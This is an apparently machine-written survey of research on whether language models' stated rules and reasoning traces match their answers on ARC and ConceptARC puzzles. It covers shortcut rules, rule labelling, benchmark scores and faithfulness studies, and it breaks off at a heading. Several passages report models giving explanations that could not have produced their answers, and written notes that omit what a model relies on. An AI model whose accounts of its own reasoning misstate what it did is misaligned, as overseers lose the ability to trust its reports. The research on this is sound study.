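# Whether a language model's stated reasoning matches its answers on abstraction puzzles

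## Abstraction puzzles and the ways a stated reason can fail to match the answer

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the same unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. The AI researcher François Chollet released the collection in 2019. AI companies now routinely report their models' scores on it and its successors as a measure of abstract reasoning.

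Those scores depend only on the final grid. A language model can also state its rule in words, but the stated rule does not always match the grid. A model may give a correct grid with a rule that does not fit the puzzle, or state a good rule and get the grid wrong. Researchers interpret these mismatches quite differently, and to follow their disagreement, readers need to know the format of the puzzles and a few distinctions that are easy to blur.

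### The format

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes the puzzle format. Each puzzle has an average of 3.3 demonstrations, which are input-output pairs that show the rule, and usually one test input. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, with a median of about 9 by 10, and each cell holds one of ten symbols, which people see as colours. The solver builds the output grid from scratch, so it must choose the grid's height and width as well as the colour of every cell.

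The answer counts only if every cell matches, so a 10 by 10 grid with 99 correct cells scores zero. Chollet allowed three tries at each test input to account for slightly ambiguous puzzles and slips in filling in the grid. The only feedback after each try is whether the answer was right or wrong. A system's score is the share of puzzles it solves.

Beger, Yi and colleagues of the Santa Fe Institute note in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) that nearly all evaluations give the model each grid as an array of numbers, with a digit from 0 to 9 standing for each colour. This is the textual setting, while in the visual setting the model receives images. The digits are assigned arbitrarily, but unlike colours, they have an order and can be added. The textual setting therefore allows rules that would hardly occur to a person looking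 at the picture.

### What Chollet wanted to measure

Chollet's complaint about earlier AI tests was that they measured skill. A developer can raise a system's skill at a known task by supplying more training data or more built-in knowledge, and the result says little about how the system would cope with something new. He proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Schematically, each task contributes

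*skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)*

to the total, averaged over a range of tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it picks up while learning. Generalization difficulty is, roughly, how much of the solution needed at test time remains unknown to someone who already has the shortest solution to the training cases. A system gets a high value if it becomes good at tasks unlike those it learned from, with little practice and little prior knowledge.

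ARC is designed to hold parts of this quantity constant rather than to compute it. Every solver gets the same few demonstrations, which fixes the experience available within a puzzle. Every puzzle is new, which is meant to stop developers from preparing solutions in advance. Puzzles should require only what psychologists call core knowledge: that the world divides into objects, that things come in small countable quantities, that shapes can contain or mirror one another, and perhaps that some processes are directed at a goal.

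Chollet acknowledged that the 1,000 original puzzles might overlap enough in their concepts for a program to succeed by some shortcut, and that his claims for the test could fail if it had "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts". He also thought the all-or-nothing score was too coarse. He would have preferred a generator that kept supplying new test inputs for the same puzzle until the solver got them right reliably. This would have tested the solver's rule on many inputs, whereas the released version of ARC generally tests it on one.

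### ConceptARC

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) argue in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that solving a single ARC puzzle does not show that a program grasps the concepts in its rule. If the rule is to count things and compare the totals, for example, a program may solve the puzzle without grasping "counting" or "greater than", by using some other strategy that happens to work on that puzzle. Many ARC puzzles are also hard for people, which makes it difficult to compare programs with people.

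The ConceptARC benchmark groups simpler puzzles under 16 concepts, including Center, Count, Inside and Outside, and Same and Different. Each concept has 10 puzzles with three test inputs each, for a total of 160 puzzles and 480 test inputs. (Later papers, including *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), count each test input as a separate task and so report 480 tasks.) The puzzles within a group vary considerably. For sameness, the solver must keep only the objects that share a shape in one puzzle, keep the lines that share an orientation in another, and decide whether the two halves of a grid are identical in a third. A solver that gets most of a group right probably has the concept, or at least something that works in mostly the same cases.

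The puzzles are easy for people. When people had three guesses at each test input, their accuracy ranged from 83% on the Order group to 97% on Clean Up. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 ranged from 3% to 33%. Moskvichev and colleagues also asked each participant who solved a test input to describe the solution in words. They excluded 55 of the 482 initial participants because their descriptions were empty or made no sense. Researchers later used the remaining descriptions as a set of human rules to compare with those of models.

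ConceptARC still scores answer grids. It tests each concept with ten puzzles, so correct grids give much stronger evidence that a solver grasps the concept than a single puzzle would, but that grasp is still inferred from the answers. Asking the solver to state its rule provides a second source of evidence, though this has its own problems.

### Grid, rule, trace and computation

A language model's response to a puzzle can have three parts. The output grid is the answer that gets scored. The stated rule is the model's description of the transformation, which it gives alongside the grid in its final answer. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text the model writes before that final answer. Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, may try and drop several candidate rules in the trace and then state just one. "Stated reasoning" covers both the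 stated rule and the trace.

The internal computation is the arithmetic inside the network that produces all of this text, including the grid. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time and computes each piece from all the text before it, so the trace can affect the grid that follows, but it does not have to. The network might compute the grid in a way that the trace does not describe, and the stated rule might be a plausible description that the model composes separately. A reader cannot tell from the text alone which of these happened.

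There are three questions to ask about any answer. Does the stated rule fit the demonstrations and use the concept the designers intended? Does the rule describe the grid the model gave? Did the rule, or the reasoning the model reports, produce that grid?

Beger and colleagues sort rules into three classes. An intended rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the puzzle was designed to test. An unintended rule also fits the demonstrations but relies on some other pattern. An incorrect rule fails on at least one demonstration. Unintended rules are possible because more than one rule always fits a handful of examples, so whether a rule counts as unintended depends on the designers' concept as well as on the grids.

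The second question is whether the rule and the grid are aligned, meaning that the rule accurately describes the grid. They can be perfectly aligned even when both are wrong. The third is whether the stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Alignment is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model whose rule describes its grid may have produced the grid some other way. If the rule does not describe the grid, the model can hardly have followed it correctly.

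### A worked example

In a tiny puzzle made up for illustration, each input is a row of three cells and each output is a single cell. In the demonstrations, 4 7 4 gives 7 and 1 5 9 gives 5. The designer's rule is "take the middle cell", so the correct output for the test row 2 6 8 is 6.

Four stated rules behave as follows, with an extra row, 6 2 8, that the solver never sees.

| Stated rule | 4 7 4 (answer 7) | 1 5 9 (answer 5) | Test row 2 6 8 | New row 6 2 8 |
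| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the middle cell | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Of the rarest values take the second smallest, or the only one | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Add 4 to the first cell | 8 | 5 | 6 | 10 (no such colour) |
| Take the largest | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

The first rule is the intended one, and the second is unintended. The second rule fits both demonstrations. In 4 7 4, 7 is the only rarest value because it appears once and 4 appears twice. In 1 5 9, all three values are equally rare, and 5 is the second smallest. The rule also gives the correct answer, 6, on the test, but on 6 2 8 it gives 6 where the intended rule gives 2. It also depends on which digits represent which colours. If the codes for two colours are swapped, so that every 6 becomes an 8 and every 8 a 6, the test row becomes 2 8 6. The middle cell is still the right one to take, but the second smallest value is now at the end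 of the row. Although the rule may look contrived, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, stated a very similar one for a ConceptARC puzzle about middle cells that Beger and colleagues describe.

The rule "add 4 to the first cell" is incorrect because it gives 8 on the first demonstration, where the answer is 7. On the test row, it happens to give the correct answer, 6. Exact-match scoring gives full marks to a model that outputs 6, whichever of these three rules it states.

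Suppose a model states "take the largest" and outputs 6. The rule is wrong because it gives 9 on the second demonstration. It also does not match the model's own grid, because the largest cell of 2 6 8 is 8. The model still scores full marks despite this contradiction. If it had output 8, the grid would match the rule, but both would be wrong.

A model can also state the right rule but give the wrong answer. Suppose it states "take the middle cell" but outputs 8, which is in a different cell. It has succeeded at rule induction (finding the rule from the demonstrations) but failed at rule application (carrying out the rule on a new input). It scores zero, the same as a model that found no rule.

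Faithfulness is harder to judge from the example. A model that states "take the middle cell" and outputs 6 passes the first two checks, but it might have picked either the middle cell or the second smallest digit and given the simpler description afterwards. Both routes lead to 6 on the test row, whereas in the row 6 2 8 the middle cell is 2 and the second smallest digit is 6. If the model repeats its rule there and outputs 6, something other than the stated rule probably produced the grid, although a simple slip is also possible. An output of 2 would count against the second-smallest route but leave other routes open.

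### Scores in December 2026

The original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1, and the leading models solve nearly all of its puzzles. In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved 21% of the hidden puzzles, as Moskvichev and colleagues recount. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, reached 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort in tests after the 2024 competition. ARC Prize, which now runs the benchmarks and a yearly contest on them, lists ten entries since June 2026 with a score of 98.5% in its *Results* table, so the score no longer separates the leading models. For this reason, *PotARCin* (2026) returns to ARC-AGI-1 instead of introducing harder puzzles, and examines whether a model that gets the grid right has a rule it can reuse on closely related inputs.

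ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format and makes the puzzles harder, though *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a human study in which people with no prior training could solve all of them. In mid-2025, ARC Prize listed o3 at 6.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 at 5.9% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.8%. The best score is now 95.8%. Beger and colleagues studied rules from those three earlier models, so their evidence comes from systems far weaker than the current ones.

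| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, highest listed | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% | 49.8% |

The first three columns of scores come from ARC Prize, and the last comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on that year's competition.

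The competition's conditions are stricter than the table's. ARC Prize's rules require entrants to publish their code and bar internet access during evaluation, so their systems cannot call models such as GPT or Claude. The target was 85% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. Faisal reports that four teams passed the target and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. This was the last ARC-AGI-2 competition.

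ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colours. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and there is no single output grid to mark. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) that the score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people need when they first play the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that human baseline. Verified scores for frontier models were 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July.

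Scores then rose to nearly 100%, but how high depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, describes two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. Compression may explain part of that gap, but the gap still suggests that a model's written notes can leave out much of what it uses to play. ARC Prize also records reasoning traces along with the moves, and its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* checks such traces against a written strategy for each game. In the December competition, where entrants had to work offline, Tufa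 Labs had the best ARC-AGI-3 score, 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for that track went unclaimed, Faisal reports.

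## The view that correct grids often rest on unintended rules

A group at the Santa Fe Institute argues that ARC scores overstate how well models reason, because models often give correct grids but state rules other than the intended ones. The group includes Claas Beger, Ryan Yi and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who helped create ConceptARC. They first posted their paper in October 2025 as *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* and later renamed it after its main idea, the distinction between performance and competence.

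Performance is how well a system does on a test, and competence is the ability the test is supposed to measure. A student who has memorised last year's answers may perform well with little competence, and a competent student may do badly if the exam paper is hard to read. Beger and colleagues consider a system competent at abstract reasoning to the extent that its answers depend on mechanisms that generalise rather than on patterns peculiar to one kind of puzzle. A score cannot show which a system relied on, so they also examine the rule the model gives with each grid. They conclude that scores overstate competence when models receive grids as digits, though they think scores can understate it when models receive images.

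The argument assumes that the model's stated rule indicates how it reached its grid. Beger and colleagues accept that this is uncertain, but they found that the stated rule described the grid in more than 90% of answers.

### How the study worked

Each model had one attempt at each of the 480 ConceptARC test inputs. Every input was given in a new conversation with its puzzle's demonstrations, so the model could not carry anything over from other puzzles. The prompt, which ARC Prize had used to test o3, asked for a single JSON object (a standard format for labelled data) with a "rule" field followed by a "grid" field.

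Beger and colleagues ran seven models but labelled the rules from only three: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They left out o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model that scored about as well as o3, and three non-reasoning models that got at most 15% of grids right. In the main textual comparison, the models could write and run Python code. o3 ran at OpenAI's "medium" effort setting, and Claude and Gemini had a reasoning budget meant to be roughly equivalent, 16,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write).

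Members of the team then read the rules by hand and compared them with reference rules from ConceptARC's designers. One person labeled each rule, a second reviewed the label, and the team discussed any disagreements. They had tried using language models for this, but the results were not good enough.

In one puzzle from the Extract Objects group, a shape lies on a patterned background, and the output is the shape alone. One person wrote that the solution is the shape on top of the background, and the team labelled this rule intended. o3's rule was to find the one colour that is absent from both the first row and the first column, crop the smallest rectangle that holds all the cells of that colour, and set everything else in the crop to 0. This rule works on all three demonstrations, so it is not incorrect, but the team labelled it unintended because it does not involve picking out an object.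 If the shape had touched the top edge of the grid, its colour would have appeared in the first row and the rule would not have selected it.

The human rules come from the 2023 ConceptARC study, whose participants saw the puzzles as pictures and drew their answers in a grid editor. Only participants who solved a test input described their rule, so there are no human rules for wrong grids.

### The rules that came with correct grids

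Judged on grids alone, o3 did slightly better than people, with 75.6% correct against 73%. The human figure counts only first guesses, so it is lower than the results from the 2023 study, which allowed three guesses. The table shows how often each kind of rule came with a correct grid.

| Solver | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
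| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, all rules | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| People, classifiable rules only | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% | – |

*The last four columns give shares of the correct grids.*

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was either unintended or incorrect, compared with about 7% of people's. Most of this gap comes from unintended rules, which work on the demonstrations but for a reason the designers did not have in mind. The share of correct grids with an unintended rule was at least five times as high for o3 as for people. Incorrect rules, which fail on the demonstrations, were only slightly more common for o3, at 6.3%, than for people, at 4.1% or 5.0% depending on whether the unclassifiable rules are included.

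Gemini's figures are much like o3's. Claude gave about as many incorrect rules as unintended ones, and its share of unintended rules was only half of o3's. It also got far fewer grids right, so its percentages are based on fewer and probably easier puzzles.

If solvers earned credit only for a correct grid with an intended rule, o3's score would drop from 75.6% to 55.0%. Gemini's would drop from 60.4% to 43.8% and Claude's from 55.0% to 44.2%, so Gemini would no longer lead Claude.

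The same calculation for people depends heavily on the 19% of their rules that the team could not classify because they were missing, unclear or did not answer the question. If nobody in this group had the intended rule in mind, the human score would be 54%, about the same as o3's. If their rules were like the rest, it would be about 66%. The first assumption seems too harsh, since someone who types a careless description may still have understood the puzzle. But even if only half of the unclassifiable rules were unintended or incorrect, the human share of such rules would rise from 7% to about 17%. People probably rely on intended rules more often than o3, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and Beger and colleagues say that future human studies should clarify it.

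(There is also a small discrepancy in the human figures. In a separate analysis of word use, the paper lists 122 unintended and 122 incorrect rules among 2,456 classified human rules. That would make both shares about 5%, which hardly affects the comparison with o3.)

Raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium produced more correct grids but did not clearly reduce the share of them that rested on unintended rules. Without Python, the grid score rose from 68.3% to 77.1%, and the share with unintended rules rose from 19.2% to 22.4%. With Python, the grid score rose from 67.9% to 75.6%, and that share fell from 24.2% to 20.9%.

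Still, o3 gave an intended rule for 412 of the 480 test inputs (86%) in at least one of four textual settings. Many of its unintended rules therefore came on puzzles where it could find the intended one.

### What people do when they get the grid wrong

The comparison is incomplete because it lacks the rules behind people's wrong grids. Perhaps people also come up with many unintended rules, but those rules tend to produce wrong grids, so the experimenters never saw them.

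LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They tried to reconstruct the rules behind wrong answers to the original ARC puzzles. For each wrong answer, they started from a program that solves the puzzle, had a language model propose small edits, and kept an edited program only if it reproduced the wrong grid exactly. They found such a program for 49% of the human errors they examined.

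Only 1.7% of those reconstructed human errors came from a program that fits every demonstration, as an unintended rule would. For two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), the figure ranged from 3.0% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort to 6.7% for Qwen3.5-27B. Edits that inserted arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in about 5% of human errors and 10% to 16% of the models' errors. Both results fit the Santa Fe group's view.

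This evidence supports the view only weakly, however. A search that starts from the correct solution and makes small changes will tend to miss rules built on a completely different idea. LeGris and colleagues also found that people and models both tend to oversimplify and to settle on rules that explain only some of the demonstrations. For the model configurations that were more accurate than people, a classifier distinguished human errors from model errors barely better than chance. The sharp contrast in stated rules is much less clear in reconstructed ones.

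### Six kinds of shortcut

Beger and colleagues call many of the unintended rules shortcuts and describe six common kinds. The kinds overlap, and some rules fit none of them. Two examples, described in detail below, fail in different circumstances.

The first relies on the digits that stand for colours. In a puzzle from the Above and Below group, each grid has two colours besides the black background. One is the main colour, and the other stands out by its position. o3's rule ignores position and goes as follows:

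1. Find the largest number in the grid.
2. From each cell with that number, look straight up the column.
3. As long as the cells above hold the other colour, with no gaps, overwrite them with the largest number.
4. Leave everything else unchanged.

This works because the colour that stands out happens to have the higher number in both demonstrations. It can fail when the colours are numbered differently. In a made-up column that reads 0, 3, 3, 8 from top to bottom, the largest number is 8, so the two 3s above it become 8s, giving 0, 8, 8, 8. If the colour that stands out is numbered 1 instead of 8, the same layout reads 0, 3, 3, 1, and the largest number is now 3. There are no 1s above the 3s, so nothing changes, whereas the intended answer is 0, 1, 1, 1.

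In the second example, a puzzle from the Top and Bottom 3D group, flat shapes overlap as if stacked on a table, and the solver has to identify the one at the bottom. Claude's rule picks the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of visible cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that contains them all. This rule would give the same answer however the colours were numbered.

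The rule is partly reasonable, because a shape that lies under others loses visible cells while its outer rectangle usually stays the same size. For example, if a solid 2 by 2 square lies on top of a 4 by 4 square, the lower square has 12 visible cells in a rectangle of 16. Its density is 0.75 and the upper square's is 1, so the rule correctly picks out the lower square.

But density also depends on an object's shape. If a five-cell plus sign lies on top of a 5 by 5 square, the plus fills 5 of the 9 cells in its rectangle, a density of 0.56, while the square still shows 20 of its 25 cells, a density of 0.80. The rule would then wrongly identify the plus as the bottom shape. According to Beger and colleagues, Claude's rule also works on the puzzle's other test inputs, so ConceptARC's scoring would not have caught this flaw.

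They call the density rule a proxy: some feature that goes along with the right answer in the demonstrations without being the concept itself. The other four kinds are:

- Rules about neighbouring cells that stand in for a spatial idea. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. In a clean-up puzzle, o3 recoloured each cell according to the majority colour among its four neighbours, without identifying the objects it was supposed to preserve.
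- Long procedures that hide a simple idea. For a puzzle that asks for one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 gave five steps that strip out the background, push the remaining cells in each row to the left, find the shortest repeating stretch across, and then do the same downwards. The procedure works on every demonstration.
- Separate cases for separate demonstrations. In a puzzle about completing a shape, o3 linked each output shape to the number of coloured cells in that demonstration and ignored the grey template that shows what the shape should be.
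- Rules that benefit from a small choice of plausible answers. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical lines, the output seems to need a cyan line either along the top or down the right side. o3's rule depended on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell, and a rule like that will be right about half the time by luck.

The last kind is the biggest problem for grid scoring, because a lucky guess between two options produces the same correct grid as understanding the rule. A few test inputs may not be enough to distinguish them.

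### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

One objection is that an unintended rule is not an error, since it fits all the evidence the solver had and nobody told the solver which concept the puzzle was about. Designers of such puzzles therefore have to decide by convention which rule is correct. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026), a set of ARC-style puzzles based on analogies with real-world objects, states explicitly that when several rules fit the examples, the correct one is the rule that is most natural to people and takes the least mental effort.

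Some unintended rules work well. Gemini's rule for inside and outside is close to how a programmer would define "outside", as the region you can reach from the edge without crossing a wall, and it would give the intended result on most new grids. The colour-number rule would fail if someone changed the numbering. Both rules get the same label, so a share of 20.9% does not mean that o3 would fail on 20.9% of its solved puzzles if the inputs changed a little.

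Beger and colleagues question whether high scores on ARC are a sign that models have acquired humanlike abstractions, as AI researchers had claimed, because a model can get such scores partly by using unintended rules. Their objection holds even if every unintended rule would work on every future grid. They grant that it can be useful for AI systems to reason in ways people do not, such as when they find new patterns in protein sequences.

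Mitchell also raised a practical worry in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), saying that people want the right answer "for the right reason, so you can trust these things". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that he finds it more productive to talk about what models can do than why they can do it. His position is easy to defend when someone can check every answer, as with a mathematical proof, but harder to defend when a model must handle new inputs that nobody will check.

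The kind of rule seems to matter in practice. Combining the study's shares for correct and wrong grids gives the following success rates for each kind.

| Model | Grid correct with an intended rule | With an unintended rule | With an incorrect rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 96% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% | 24% |

o3's grid was almost always right when it stated an intended rule, but wrong almost half the time when it stated an unintended one, which by definition works on all the demonstrations. Of o3's wrong grids, 52% came with an unintended rule and 36% with an incorrect one, so o3 most often failed by stating a rule that fitted the demonstrations and then giving the wrong answer on the test.

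A hard puzzle could produce both an odd rule and a wrong grid without one causing the other. The figures in Claude's row are also a little too low, because about 20 of its "wrong" grids had the right cells in a format the prompt had not asked for, such as with brackets around the rows. Even so, the large gap between 96% and 55% counts against the idea that unintended rules are just unusual descriptions of the right method.

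### Where shortcuts cluster

Shortcuts are spread unevenly over the 16 concepts, which suggests that they are not only a matter of wording. Among the models' textual rules that fit the demonstrations, an average of 30% were unintended, but the figure was 71% for Top and Bottom 3D, 52% for Clean Up and 45% for Horizontal and Vertical.

o3 also got its lowest scores on two of those three concepts. It got 53.3% of grids right on Top and Bottom 3D and 46.7% on Clean Up, where people got 89%. Beger and colleagues found that few of the rules for Top and Bottom 3D mentioned depth. Most used more superficial features, such as density or how outer rectangles intersect. On Clean Up, models could describe simple alternating lines but had trouble saying which cells belonged together as an object.

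The researchers suspect that the models lack a strong sense of objects and rely instead on general-purpose features (outer rectangles, links between neighbouring cells and paths to the edge of the grid). This would explain why similar shortcuts appear across quite different concepts. Low grid scores on Clean Up could have another cause, since the solver has to reproduce almost the entire grid without error. On Count, where the output is often a single short row or column, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%.

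### Object words and grid words

To test the suspicion about objects, Beger and colleagues made one list of object words, such as "shape", "square", "line" and "triangle", and one of grid words, such as "cell", "pixel", "row", "value" and "coordinate". They then counted the rules that contained at least one word from each list. They included only rules that came with correct grids: 2,456 from people, 363 from o3, 290 from Gemini and 261 from Claude.

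People were much more likely than models to use object words, and models were much more likely to use grid words. The difference held within intended, unintended and incorrect rules. Models also used object words less often in their unintended rules than in their intended ones, while people used them about as often in both. So when people depart from the intended rule, they usually still have another rule about objects. In a separate count, people used words tied to each concept, such as "above" and "beneath" for Above and Below, more often than models did for 13 of the 16 concepts, though sometimes by a small margin.

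The researchers call this analysis preliminary, partly because they chose the words after reading the rules. A more basic problem is that the models received arrays of numbers, which are naturally described in terms of rows and values, while people saw coloured shapes and described those. The word counts may therefore reflect the format of the input as much as the reasoning.

This objection applies to the whole human comparison. The colour-number shortcut is the clearest case, because someone who sees a picture cannot use it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes the related complaint that a test designed without language to be fair to people may be unfair to language models, since a five-year-old can draw on visual processing that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

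Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits. They reply that they are disputing claims about humanlike abstraction that AI researchers based on scores from this same encoding. This works as a defence of their main point, but neither it nor the comparison of 20.9% with 3.9% shows that models are more prone to shortcuts than people would be under the same conditions. Giving the models images instead does not settle the question, because o3 could run Python code on the images and so could turn them back into numbers. With images, 19.3% of its correct grids still came with unintended rules.

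### Whether newer models still do this

The three models date from the first half of 2025 and are far weaker than today's. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), more than ten times Claude Sonnet 4's score. Bubeck has dismissed some earlier critical work on AI reasoning for this reason, telling Quanta Magazine that a set of negative results from Apple reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He was not talking about the Santa Fe study, but its findings may also not hold for newer models.

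Nobody appears to have published a study that sorts the stated rules of 2026 frontier models into intended, unintended and incorrect. The share of unintended rules may have fallen sharply, or it may have stayed the same while grid scores rose, as roughly happened when o3 used more reasoning effort. Beger and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, a later model, got fewer ARC grids right when symbols replaced the digits, which suggests that at least some dependence on the numbers persisted after o3.

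*PotARCin*, from the same institute, comes closest to a rule-level test of newer models, covering GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models. In one part, the model has to write its rule as a Python program that gives the right output for the demonstrations, the original test input and hundreds of further examples of the same puzzle. On 50 puzzles the team wrote from scratch, 6% to 25% of the programs passed, depending on the model. This is a tougher standard than describing a rule in a sentence, and most of the models ran at low effort. The test also measures something slightly different, because a program can pass with a shortcut that works on all the examples, or fail because of a bug even if its idea is right.

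Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) approach the question without using stated rules in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They generated 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts and examined open-weight models' internal activations as the models read the demonstrations. In Qwen3.5-27B, they tested whether puzzles that share a property produce more similar activations than puzzles that do not, where chance is 50%. At the layer where the effect was strongest, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles that share an operation, such as recolouring or moving something, and 64.5% for puzzles that share a concept, such as Inside and Outside.

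The model therefore seems to group puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by the concept the designers had in mind. Recolouring and moving are still real abstractions that hold across many puzzles, so the model seems to represent more than numbers in an array. It may arrive at unintended rules because it represents what to do more clearly than the relation that decides where to do it. But Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model uses these patterns when it answers.

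Their work also complicates repeating the original study on newer models. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have seen its puzzles in training. The eight open-weight reasoning models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54% on the original puzzles and 31% on the new ones. The new puzzles may be harder, but a fresh set would still be safer for labeling the rules of a 2026 model.

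## The view that answers do not come from the stated reasoning

The Santa Fe group treats a model's stated rule as a rough guide to how the model reached its grid, and worries that the rule is often not the intended one. Other researchers doubt that the rule is a guide at all. They suspect that the network reaches the grid in some way the explanation doesn't describe, much as a person who recognises a face at once might mention the nose when asked how. If they are right, sorting stated rules into intended and unintended ones reveals little about how models solve puzzles.

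This claim needs evidence from correct grids that the stated rule could not have produced. A wrong rule alongside a correct grid is not enough, because a wrong rule can happen to give the correct grid, as "add 4 to the first cell" did in the small made-up puzzle. There are 10^100 ways to colour a 10 by 10 grid, so a model will almost never find the correct one by luck, and if the stated rule could not have produced it, some other computation almost certainly did.

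### GPT-4's correct grids and faulty explanations

Early evidence on ARC comes from Lee, Sim and colleagues (2024), who checked the solution process as well as the grid in *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that accepts long prompts, 100 random puzzles from ARC's evaluation set. They tried three prompting methods and ran each one five times:

- Chain-of-thought prompting showed the model a worked example with its reasoning, then the puzzle.
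- Least-to-most prompting had the model split the puzzle into sub-questions and answer them in order, with the grid from each step included in the prompt for the next.
- Tree-of-thoughts prompting had the model produce several candidates at each stage and vote for the most promising.

| Prompting method | Correct grid | Correct grid and correct process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 10.2% | 4.0% |
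| Least to most | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Tree of thoughts | 6.2% | 2.4% |

With chain-of-thought prompting, about 60% of the correct grids came with a faulty process. Each run produced only 10 or 11 correct grids, and 2 to 6 of those had a correct process. Lee and colleagues do not say who judged the processes or by what standard, so it is hard to know how they treated vague explanations.

Their main example shows why this matters. The input contains several 5 by 5 objects, and the correct output is the object with the most black squares. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 sorted the objects and picked the middle one, which was the correct object. Lee and colleagues count this as a flawed process, partly because it was unclear how the model had sorted the objects. (With the other two methods, the model correctly set out to select one object but misidentified the objects in the test input.)

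Suppose three objects have 3, 9 and 5 black squares, from left to right. If the model sorts them by position, the middle one has 9 black squares and the rule gives the right answer by luck. If it sorts them by the number of black squares, the middle one has 5 and the rule gives a wrong answer, so a correct grid would have to come from something other than the rule. An explanation that leaves out the sorting order fits both cases, so the gap between 10.2% and 4.0% probably includes some rules that gave the right answer by luck and some explanations that had nothing to do with the answer.

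In a second experiment, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, tried 400 of ARC's training puzzles five times each and solved 83 of them at least once. Lee and colleagues read its explanations for those 83 and found that in 35 of them (42%), the proposed solution could not have produced the correct answer. They conclude that language models "derive outcomes unrelated to their reasoning process".

Some of those answers may come from memory. The training puzzles have been public since 2019, and Lee and colleagues suspect GPT-4o may have seen some of them in training, partly because it did badly on 100 new examples they generated for each puzzle.

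GPT-4o may instead have had a sound method and described it badly. Whether an explanation "could not" give the answer depends on how a reader interprets a few sentences of English, and a missing detail can make a sound method look unworkable. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) points out that people can learn a rule without being able to put it into words, and suggests that the same may be true of models.

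If a model is merely bad at describing its method, the view is still right in a sense, because the grid did not come from the stated reasoning. But such a model may do well on new inputs, while one that retrieved its answer from memory will probably fail on them.

### Stating a rule and answering a new example

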